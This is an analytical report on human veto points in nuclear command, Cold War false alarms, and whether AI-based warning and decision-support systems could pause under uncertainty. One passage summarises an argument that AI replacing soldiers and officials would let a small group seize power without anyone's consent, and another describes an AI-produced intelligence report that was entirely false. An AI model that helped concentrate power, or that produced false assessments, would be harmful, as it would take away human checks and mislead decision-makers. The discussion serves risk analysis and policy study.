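# Human veto points in nuclear and military command, and whether automated systems can pause under uncertainty

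## Where a decision to use force can be stopped

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment a government uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order to the crews who would fire them. A *veto point* is a step in a chain of command where a person, rule or device can stop or delay an action. Nuclear command has several of these. A warning officer can judge an alarm false, a launch officer can choose not to turn a key, and a lock stays shut without its code.

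Several times since 1945, a veto point has stopped a response to a false or ambiguous warning, and much of the credit has gone to people who hesitated. Armed forces are now starting to use artificial intelligence to detect and assess threats, so whether a machine can hesitate usefully has become a practical question. A *pause* here means stopping or delaying an action because there is not enough evidence to justify it. Opinion is divided into four camps. The first would keep relying on people to pause, and the second thinks engineers can build the pause into the machine. The third rejects the pause because an enemy who expects hesitation may fear retaliation less. The fourth would allow more time for decisions, so that nobody has to hesitate under time pressure.

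### From satellite to silo

More is public about the American chain of command than about any other, and *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) has the fullest timetable. Blair, a former missile launch officer, campaigned for years against launch on warning, which means firing after detecting an attack but before it lands. The timetable assumes a Russian attack with land-based missiles and counts from their launch.

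| Minutes after launch | Step | What could stop the process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' exhaust | Little; the data go straight to the warning crews |
| By 4 | Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence in an attack | A crew that reports no confidence |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and dial in advisers | Senior officers who doubt the warning |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president | Advice to wait |
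| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight | Radars that find nothing |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | The president |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives the order and proves identity | A wrong code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon formats and sends the launch order | Officers who question the order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles | Codes that do not match; crews who refuse |
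| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | Nothing |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode | |

In the opening minutes, the only evidence comes from satellites, which detect the heat of rocket engines and relay the data to NORAD (the joint US–Canadian warning command), STRATCOM (Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces) and the Pentagon's command centre. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a US attack assessment draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. This is called "dual phenomenology". But the radars can't detect the missiles until they come within range. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study that draws on interviews with former officials, puts the wait at roughly ten minutes and warns that a president under pressure might order a launch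 before the radar report came in.

The worse a warning looks, the fewer people examine it before it reaches the president. Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that officers first try to confirm what is happening and then bring in more senior people in stages, with the president last. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably connect the president at once. To guard against false alarms, the gravest warnings should get the most scrutiny, but it is hard to see how they could when the missiles take half an hour to arrive.

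The emergency call becomes a formal "decision conference" once the president wants to discuss strike options. A military aide carries the briefcase that holds those options, and the president proves their identity with a code from a card. The Pentagon then converts the president's choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which includes the codes that unlock the missiles. Launch crews compare the message with sealed codes in their own safes. They can launch land-based missiles within two minutes of receiving the order, and nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

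Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary considerably. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) cites analysts who put it at under ten minutes. Blair's timetable allows seven, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows at most two or three. Much of the difference probably comes from what each figure includes. Lewis excludes the time needed to confirm an attack, whereas Blair has the president deliberating while radar crews are still confirming it. If confirmation came at minute 15 and the president had to decide by minute 17, only two of Blair's seven minutes would remain for considering the radar evidence. Missiles from submarines near the coast might arrive in half the time, too soon for Blair's timetable to be followed.

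These deadlines apply only to the land-based missiles, which sit in known silos, and proposals to end launch on warning start from that fact. In Blair's timetable, American submarines start firing at minute 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed. A president may also let the deadline pass. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that current policy permits "riding out" an attack, which means waiting until it has landed and then retaliating with the forces that survive.

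### Always and never

Governments want nuclear weapons to always launch when the proper authority orders it and never otherwise, but these goals conflict. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) treats this "always/never dilemma" as the fundamental problem of the field. The Pentagon's statement of purpose for nuclear command includes both the authorised use of nuclear weapons and the prevention of accidental or unauthorised use.

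A lock that opens only with a code from the capital keeps a rogue crew from firing a nuclear weapon. If an enemy strike cuts communication with the capital, the lock also keeps a loyal crew from retaliating. The government can fix that by giving codes or authority to commanders in the field, but those commanders could then start a nuclear war on their own judgment. Arceneaux argues that states that delegate in this way early in a crisis make nuclear use more likely, even if neither side crosses an established red line.

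The American land-based missile force shows how designers have balanced the two demands. According to Knight-Boyle, each squadron of 50 missiles has five launch crews of two officers. A crew casts one vote when both officers turn their keys together, and two votes launch the missiles. An unauthorised launch would therefore need at least four willing officers, as well as unlock codes that arrive only with a launch order.

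Individual refusals are unlikely to stop a launch. Suppose each officer had an independent one-in-ten chance of refusing. A single crew would then fail to vote 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). The squadron fails to launch only if no more than one of its five crews votes, which has a probability of 0.19⁵ + 5 × 0.81 × 0.19⁴, or about 0.6%. Pairing the officers guards against one who wants to fire without orders, but because only two crews need to vote, a launch can proceed even if some officers refuse. Knight-Boyle observes that six officers could refuse and the launch would still go ahead, which is right if the six make up three whole crews. Four refusals in four different crews would block it, but that would take luck or coordination.

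### Judgment, consent and devices

Veto points differ in what a person or mechanism contributes to the stop.

Some veto points depend on judgment. An officer looks at the evidence and may reclassify the alarm, as a warning crew does when it reports no confidence that an attack is under way. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, exercised this kind of veto in 1983 when he decided that a computer's report of five American missiles was probably false (Messmer, 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*).

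Other veto points depend on consent, so nothing happens until more than one person agrees. The standard example of this arrangement, usually called the two-person rule, is the two-officer missile crew. A submarine launch reportedly takes four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer.

The United States has also used coded locks, called permissive action links, since the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Crews use the sealed cards in their safes to check that orders are authorised.

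A code can establish who sent an order but not whether the warning behind it was true, so an authentic order can rest on a false alarm. The missile crew's consent has much the same limit, because the crew has almost no idea why the order came and presumes that it is lawful. Knight-Boyle rates the American safeguards as strong against accidental or unauthorised launch, but finds that protection against miscalculation depends on people. Even those stronger safeguards have had lapses. Blair recalled an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

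So against a false warning, judgment does nearly all the work, and nearly all of it has to happen before minute 17.

### Sole authority

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and the order needs nobody else's agreement. The National Security Council adopted this as policy in 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. According to Dumbacher, President Truman introduced the practice at the end of the Second World War to limit what generals could do.

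Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the president's launch order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman is in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the "chain of command." The system is "not designed to debate the decision," according to former CIA director Michael Hayden.

Officers' duty to refuse an illegal order is the nearest thing to a veto below the president, but it is a weak one. The Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Kehler similarly thinks an officer who receives an unexplained launch order should ask what is happening and why, and convene the advisers, before anyone refuses. Only the officers at the command centre and the head of STRATCOM, not the crews further down, would know enough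 to ask.

Such questions work best when no attack appears to be under way. The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes between the president waking up the military and the military waking up the president. In the first case, the president calls unexpectedly, and officers can take as long as they like over their questions. In the second, screens show an attack, so officers have only minutes, and the warning seems to justify the order. False alarms belong to the second case, where this informal check is weakest.

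Officials have sometimes tried to add an informal check on a president's launch orders. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, worried by President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a launch order. In the last days of President Trump's first term, Milley asked officers to call him if they received such an order. Knight-Boyle notes that the officers would have had no obligation to comply with either request.

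### Where machines come in

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over an automated system. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, it acts unless a supervisor steps in. With the human *out of the loop*, it acts and nobody has the chance to intervene. The first two can look alike on an organisation chart, since both show a person at a console, but if the operator is slow or confused, the first system waits and the second goes ahead. A Senate bill in the 119th U.S. Congress counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous because they too can "select and engage targets" without further input.

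American policy favors keeping a human *in* the loop. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised this for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. Including "informing" is ambitious, because the promise then covers the assessment of warnings as well as the launch. Congress later adopted a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires positive human action. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found it unclear whether either country had taken any step in line with what they had agreed.

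The word "AI" covers several sorts of software, and a pause would look different in each.

*Rule-based automation* follows instructions that people wrote, for example to report a launch when a heat source passes a certain brightness. As Messmer notes, its decisions are consistent and repeatable. But it halts only under conditions that its programmers thought of.

A *trained classifier*, often a neural network, learns from examples to sort inputs into categories such as missile and non-missile. It typically scores each answer, and designers can set a score below which it should withhold its answer. It is hard to trace how the classifier reaches an answer.

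A *language model* produces text, which can summarise intelligence, recommend a course of action, or express uncertainty. The uncertainty expressed may not match how likely the model is to be wrong.

An *agent* is usually a language model that people have connected to tools and given a goal. It takes a series of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next, so halting it midway may leave a job half done.

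By late 2026 such software had entered American nuclear operations mostly in peripheral roles. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes early warning as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the data and assessing the threat. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had announced plans for software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to filter out false missile tracks by speed, shape and altitude. Dumbacher describes most of the current modernisation as a move from analogue to digital, with planning, intelligence data and early warning the likely places for more advanced software. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning,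 intelligence analysis and office work, though efforts to use AI in the cybersecurity of nuclear command continued. None of these public accounts describes a machine with authority to launch, though classified programmes may go further.

AI has spread much further into the conventional operations that could lead to a nuclear crisis. The main form is *decision support*, software that assesses, summarises or recommends but does not act. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) discusses a case that CNN reported in September 2026. During the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report had identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report, which an analyst had used AI to produce, was entirely false. Military planes were already in the air when someone found the mistake, and the public account does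 not describe how it was found. People made every decision in this episode, and it took place well before the first row of Blair's timetable, at a stage where none of the codes, keys and conferences apply.

### What makes a pause comparable

A warning computer that crashes has stopped without assessing the alarm, unlike an officer who studies it and finds it unconvincing. A machine's pause must meet five conditions to be comparable with a good human one.

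1. *It responds to real doubt, including doubt its designers did not foresee.* A rule that halts the process whenever satellite and radar disagree covers a doubt that somebody wrote down in advance. It does nothing if both are wrong in the same way.
2. *It stops the action.* A caveat on page three of a briefing is no pause unless the process has to wait until someone has dealt with it.
3. *It holds under time pressure.* A safeguard that operators switch off, skip or wave through when minutes are short will be missing on the one occasion that matters.
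4. *It does not depend on the source that raised the alarm.* A second program that rereads the same satellite data can repeat the first program's mistake with added confidence.
5. *Someone answers for it.* A person or office has to own the choice of when the system holds back, and has to bear the blame for a wrong halt as well as for a wrong launch.

Most of the existing veto points would fail at least one of these. A permissive action link can stop the action however fast events move and doesn't depend on the satellites, but it can't respond to doubt. A radar that finds no missiles gives independent grounds for doubt, but it stops nothing unless a person decides to wait. The warning crew can respond to a doubt nobody planned for, and can keep the alarm from reaching the president by reporting no confidence in it. But the crew has about three minutes, and its main evidence comes from the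 satellites that raised the alarm. The president can stop everything and is accountable for the result, but may have two minutes left when the one independent check on the satellites arrives.

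## The case for human hesitation

In the summer of 1980, after NORAD's computers had twice in one week reported Soviet missiles that did not exist, US defence secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter that some other malfunction might cause another false alert. Brown did not expect such an alert to lead to war. He called the officers who read the warning data "human safeguards" and wrote that with them in place there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents on the alarms, includes his memos.

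People who want to keep relying on human judgment usually go further than Brown and argue that a machine in the same position would have done worse. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that in each of three Cold War crises, a person's judgment was better than the doctrine of the day, and a machine trained on that doctrine might have started a nuclear war. The evidence for this position comes mainly from six episodes, and historians disagree about at least three of them.

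### Submarine B-59, October 1962

Four Soviet diesel submarines sailed for Cuba at the start of October 1962, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. By 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, an American carrier group had surrounded one of them, B-59. Its batteries were almost flat, the temperature inside was 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting from the carbon dioxide. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. The Americans were dropping small explosive charges as a signal to surface, but the crew could not tell these from an attack. Vadim Orlov, who led the boat's radio-intercept team, recalled in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* that it was like sitting in a metal barrel under a sledgehammer.

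In Orlov's account, Savitsky lost his temper, ordered the nuclear torpedo readied and shouted that the war might already have started. He then consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was aboard B-59, and decided to surface.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, told a different story in a 2012 interview with the National Security Archive (2022). In this version, B-59 had already surfaced, and Savitsky thought the American planes and ships harassing it were attacking. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

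All of this rests on late recollection. The brigade's commanders left the incident out of the report to Moscow they drafted in December 1962, and they tried to suppress the story for almost forty years. Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but his only known public statement, a talk in 1997, omits both the nuclear torpedo and his own part. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, Arkhipov says that a searchlight blinded Savitsky, who "physically could not give any orders", and that by the time Savitsky could see again it was clear that the plane was firing past the boat. None of these accounts describes the vote found in a popular version, in which three officers voted on whether to fire and Arkhipov alone voted no.

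Savitsky probably did call for the torpedo, since two more officers from B-59 later supported that part of the story. Arkhipov's decisive role is less certain, and a blocked stairway may also have helped prevent the firing. But if the accounts are even roughly right, very little else would have prevented it. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, notes that Soviet naval crews had custody of their nuclear weapons at sea and that the weapons did not yet have coded locks. Standing instructions let a captain use conventional weapons without orders if someone attacked him, so much depended on how Savitsky interpreted the gunfire. A nuclear torpedo would probably have destroyed at least one American warship, when most of President Kennedy's advisers had already recommended air strikes on Cuba.

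### The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980

The American false alarms are much better documented. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979) told President Carter that the display had shown more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles because a test scenario had entered the live system. Newspapers blamed an operator who had loaded the wrong training tape, and the event is still called the training tape incident. The more likely cause was software being tested on NORAD's computers, though NORAD could never reproduce the failure exactly.

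American procedure had three levels of emergency conference. Duty officers held the first to look at ambiguous data, more senior commanders joined the second, and the third brought in the president. The Pentagon convened the second. Within a minute of the first alarm, officers had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing. They declared the attack false in under six minutes by Brown's count, or eight by the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. In the meantime, ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. It helped that relations with Moscow were fairly calm, which made some people doubt the warning from the beginning, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

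At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's display cleared and then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine missiles. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated for the Senate and reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the crews soon stopped believing the warnings because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

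The cause was a faulty chip. NORAD tested its communication lines by continuously sending a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD reproduced the fault three days later while looking for it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war. But GAO, Congress's auditor, wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", and it testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments can be right, because while no American officer moved towards a launch, Soviet officers might have noticed the alert and responded with one of their own. When reporters raised that possibility in 1980,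 a defence official would not rule it out.

The crews compared one source with another and believed the sensors that showed nothing. That took composure, but a program could have made much the same comparison. SAC later told its duty officers to make this comparison routinely, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

One story from these alarms suggests that a person could have been the weak point. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning by a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he was a minute from telephoning the president when a third call reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979,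 but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits better because the 1979 alarm began shortly before nine in the morning, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, and the chip that typed 2s in the 1980 alarm could easily have produced the figure 2,200.

The warning crews routinely sorted real threats from false ones. Between January 1979 and June 1980, they held 147 first-level conferences about detections of possible threats to North America. Only four alarms went to the second level in that period, and none had ever gone to the third.

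### Petrov's five missiles, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow where staff checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out a likely cause. The satellite's designers had it view the missile fields in Montana at a shallow angle to keep background sunlight low. Near the equinox, the satellite, the missile fields and the sun could line up. High clouds would then reflect sunlight straight into sensors designed to detect the glow of rocket exhaust.

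According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, Petrov had heard in many briefings that an American attack would be massive, and he decided that nobody starts a war with five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new. He checked for visual confirmation of the launches before deciding, then told the next command centre that the alarm was false. Overruling the system took some nerve, because its designers were proud of having left the assessment to computers.

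But several levels of command stood between Petrov and a launch: the command centres of the early-warning army, the air defence forces and the General Staff, and above them the political leadership. An alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000), so he could not have kept it from his superiors. On Podvig's account of Soviet procedure, even if everyone had believed the alarm, they would at that point have issued at most a "preliminary command", which opens the channels for a launch order but does not launch anything. The General Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Soviet planners had considered launch on warning and rejected it, partly because their radars would detect incoming missiles too late to allow a decision.

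Petrov therefore probably did not prevent a nuclear war single-handedly, although many retellings say he did. His decision still mattered. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he, as the responsible officer, had confirmed the alarm, but they would have found it harder to dismiss. They would have had little besides the same satellite data until missiles came within range of the ground radars. A preliminary command would also have made Soviet forces ready to receive a launch order, in one of the tensest months of the Cold War.

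### Perroots and Able Archer, November 1983

Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Brookings recounts that crews at one point put dummy warheads on their aircraft. Soviet forces responded by readying weapons with real warheads. American intelligence noticed, and Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general responsible for intelligence in Europe, advised against raising the alert level of American forces in response.

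Unlike a false alarm, this case involved real Soviet preparations, and the doubt was about what they meant. According to the Brookings account, Perroots understood that the Soviets were reacting to the exercise. But the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed the episode in 1990, thought his decision was lucky and ill-informed, and attributed it to instinct. Perroots later wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known then what he learned afterwards. This complicates the case for human judgment, because his restraint may have depended on not knowing how worried the Soviets were.

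Accounts still differ on how worried Soviet leaders were. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that they saw no real danger of imminent war. The 1990 board criticised that estimate as overconfident and thought the fear might have been genuine. The historian Simon Miles has since argued that Soviet intelligence understood the exercise well and that there was no war scare among the leadership. If Miles is right, an American alert would have raised tensions in an already bad year without bringing the two sides close to war. If the fear was genuine, an alert would have left both sides with nuclear weapons loaded at close range and some reason to fear a surprise attack.

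### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Moscow weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. They thought the rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps meant to blind Russia's radars ahead of a larger attack. The alarm went up to President Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes of the alarm, further tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

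Podvig's description of the procedure suggests that a launch order was further off in this incident than writers often imply when they call it the closest a leader has come to giving one because of a false alarm. The briefcases let leaders send the preliminary command, but a launch order would normally have had to wait for confirmation of the attack. There is also no good evidence that one person's doubts changed the outcome. Mostly, the radar crews kept watching until it was obvious that the alarm was false.

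Russia might be less willing to wait now. Since 2020, its published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons if it has "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, although Podvig suspects that the basic procedure has not changed.

### Where the six pauses came from

| Episode | A person's judgment | A procedure | A second sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | Main source; Arkhipov's share is uncertain | Little; rules allowed fire in response to an attack | None |
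| NORAD test data, 1979 | Crews noticed the anomalies | Emergency conference | Main source: satellites and radars detected nothing |
| NORAD chip, 1980 | Crews saw that the numbers made no sense | Telephone checks and conferences | Main source: satellites and radars detected nothing |
| Petrov, 1983 | Main source at his level | Higher command centres; waiting for explosions | None that settled the matter in time |
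| Able Archer, 1983 | Main source: Perroots | None known | None |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Unclear | Waiting for confirmation | None needed; the same radar gathered more data |

Human judgment was the main factor in three of the six cases, the three whose histories are most disputed. In the two NORAD alarms, people acted sensibly on evidence from machines. According to PBS's account of the nuclear false alarms, the most important strategic role of early-warning satellites has been to reassure leaders that no attack was under way.

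### Knowledge from outside the sensor data

The best argument for human judgment is that people knew relevant facts that weren't in the warning data. The satellite data in Petrov's bunker showed five apparent launches, but he also knew that a real attack would involve far more missiles and that the equipment was new and might be unreliable. Perroots knew that NATO was holding an exercise that the Soviets could be reacting to, and American officials in 1979 knew that there was no crisis with Moscow. A system that receives only sensor data lacks this information, and its designers can't list in advance every fact that might make an alarm implausible.

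They also could not easily teach it from examples. As Messmer points out, there is very little data from nuclear crises, and each crisis depends on the history and strategic culture of the countries involved. A system trained on other kinds of crisis might misread the signals in a nuclear one.

One reply is that a programmer could have turned Petrov's best reason, which he had learned in a briefing, into a rule that any attack with only a handful of missiles is probably an error. But that rule is risky because, as Brookings argues, another officer or a machine might have taken five missiles for an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. Petrov also knew things that pointed towards war. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, and relations with Washington were terrible. He had to decide which facts should count, and that is much harder to write down than a rule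 about the number of missiles.

The claim that a machine would have launched is weaker. For Petrov's case, Brookings assumes that Soviet doctrine probably called for immediate retaliation. If Podvig is right, it called for waiting until warheads had exploded, and a machine that had learned it accurately would have waited too. The claim is stronger for the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy chose a blockade and diplomacy against the advice of almost everyone around him. A machine trained on the prevailing views of 1962 might well have recommended air strikes. Brookings also concedes that very good AI might have favoured restraint in all three of its cases, perhaps more than some people would have.

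The contrast between people and machines was also sharper in 1983, when only people had outside knowledge to draw on. A modern language model can process news reports, exercise schedules and political briefings along with the radar data, and its training data probably includes accounts of Petrov, though it may not weigh this information well.

### Fear, blame and disobedience

People also have something to lose. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, answered the phone and learned that a submarine had apparently launched a missile off the coast of Oregon. A radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that he found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. Supporters of human control want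 that reaction from anyone who handles such a warning, because someone who dreads the consequences has a strong reason to look for a mistake.

But fear does not always lead to restraint. By Orlov's account, Savitsky expected to die and wanted to sink the American ships. Brzezinski thought everyone would be dead in half an hour, so he did not wake his wife, but he still believed that the United States had to retaliate. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that officials might have been more nervous during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 if relations with Moscow had been worse or a Soviet missile test had coincided with them. They might then have launched the bombers.

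The argument from responsibility has a similar difficulty. A person who will have to answer for a decision has a reason to take care over it, and investigators have someone to question afterwards. Petrov later said he hadn't wanted to make a mistake. But although he had been right, he received a reprimand for departing from protocol. He believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat for a system that the Soviet Union had rushed into service. Officers who saw this might reasonably have concluded it was safer to pass the next alarm upwards without comment.

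Still, he was able to depart from the protocol. The outcome might have been very different if the officer on duty had simply trusted the system, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017). People can disregard instructions that seem wrong, whereas engineers usually try to prevent machines from doing so. This freedom is also dangerous, because it allows an officer to fire without an order.

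Soviet leaders kept some human judgment in nuclear launch decisions even where they had a strong reason to remove it. They feared that an American strike would kill them before they could retaliate, and in the 1980s they discussed a fully automatic mode for Perimeter, their backup launch system. This mode would have sent the launch order itself after detecting nuclear explosions and losing contact with the leadership. Podvig reports that the idea never had enough support and that Perimeter never operated this way, so someone in the chain of command still had to assess the situation.

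### Refusing the order

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major and Vietnam veteran training to be a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and eventually discharged him. At his hearing, it said that a launch officer did not need to know whether a launch order was lawful. Hering replied, "I do have a need to know, because I am a human being."

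American military law lets officers refuse some orders. They must obey lawful orders, and courts-martial presume an order is lawful unless it is plainly illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. Obeying a plainly illegal order is no defence, a principle the Nuremberg trials made famous. In 2017 General John Hyten, then the head of Strategic Command, said he would tell a president if a nuclear order was illegal and then work with the president on lawful options.

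Hyten would have known enough to make that judgment, but a launch officer like Hering would not. The chance of a refusal may still restrain a leader who has to act through other people. The leader must consider whether they will go along, and may never give an order they would probably refuse. This is hard to show for nuclear weapons, because orders never given leave no record.

The coup that Soviet hardliners attempted in August 1991 offers better evidence. Members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A single refusal may achieve much less. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the authorities removed him and the army went in anyway. Refusal is an effective check only when too many soldiers refuse for the authorities to replace them.

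*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, argues that seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who might refuse. If machines could do those people's jobs, a small group that controlled the machines would no longer need their consent. Designers could try to make the machines refuse unlawful orders, but that protection would depend on who could change the machines' instructions. Human refusal does not reliably protect the law either, since troops may also decline to defend an elected government.

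This argument applies more to ordinary armed forces than to nuclear ones. A few refusals would rarely stop an American nuclear launch, so replacing missile crews with machines would remove only a small check. Replacing infantry and police would remove the need to persuade many thousands of people.

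## The case that machines can be built to pause

Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, used Petrov and Perroots as a model for software, though they are usually cited as evidence for keeping people in charge. Both officers received alarming information and rejected the obvious interpretation. Sankaran proposed an algorithm with the same task. During an apparent attack, it would gather the evidence that no attack was happening and present it to the decision-makers.

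Sankaran writes that American warning systems already relieve some of the stress on senior officials by sorting data that would otherwise be far too much to take in within a few minutes. The systems do little to relieve the fear of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote that the decision-maker's role shrinks to endorsing what the sensors and communication systems report. An algorithm that looked for reasons to doubt those reports would give a president something to weigh against them. Sankaran suggests training it on past false alerts so that it could quickly compare a new alert with them.

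The broader argument for an engineered pause is that a program does not panic. It can take account of how rare attacks are every time an alarm sounds, at any hour, and its designers can prevent it from proceeding until a second source confirms the warning.

Nobody appears to have built Sankaran's adviser, at least in public. The nearest thing is software that filters alarms, such as Northrop Grumman's program for rejecting false missile tracks. Agahi describes two other possible checks: comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and searching sensor readings for patterns that suggest faulty equipment. Similar pattern checks on the warning messages might have caught the faulty chip that put 2s in them in 1980. Chinese military researchers have published several studies of what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them, according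 to *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026).

But the customers mostly want speed. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit invited bids for data-combining software in September 2026 and wanted results "fast enough to drive operational decisions", according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). Richter and Tom cite a 2018 survey of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which the main worry was missing a real attack. Speed could still help with restraint, since faster analysis might leave leaders more time to decide, as Messmer notes. Filters, though, remove weak alarms before anyone senior sees them, whereas Sankaran's adviser would deal with an alarm that had passed every filter.

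### What one alarm is worth

How much to believe an alarm depends on the sensor's reliability and on the *base rate*, which is how often attacks happen. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and that the warning system detects 99% of attacks and produces one false alarm a year.

At that rate, an attack comes about once in 274 years, and the system raises 274 false alarms in that time. So when an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is about 1 in 275, or 0.36%.

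Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to extend. It multiplies the odds of an attack before the alarm by a *likelihood ratio*, the chance of an alarm on a day with an attack divided by the chance of one on a day without. Here the ratio is 0.99 ÷ (1/365), or about 361. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 1 in 100,000 gives odds of about 0.0036 after the alarm. An attack is now hundreds of times more likely than before the alarm, but still very unlikely.

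Detecting every attack instead of 99% of them would barely change this figure. Cutting false alarms to one every ten years would raise it to about 3.5%. But designers can't cut them to zero. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 STRATCOM manual on missile warning, which newer procedures may have replaced. According to the manual, operators can adjust the rate of false reports, but it "can never be eliminated". Commanders accepted more false warnings in exchange for faster ones when missiles were aimed at troops in a regional war, but the standard for an attack on the United States was much stricter.

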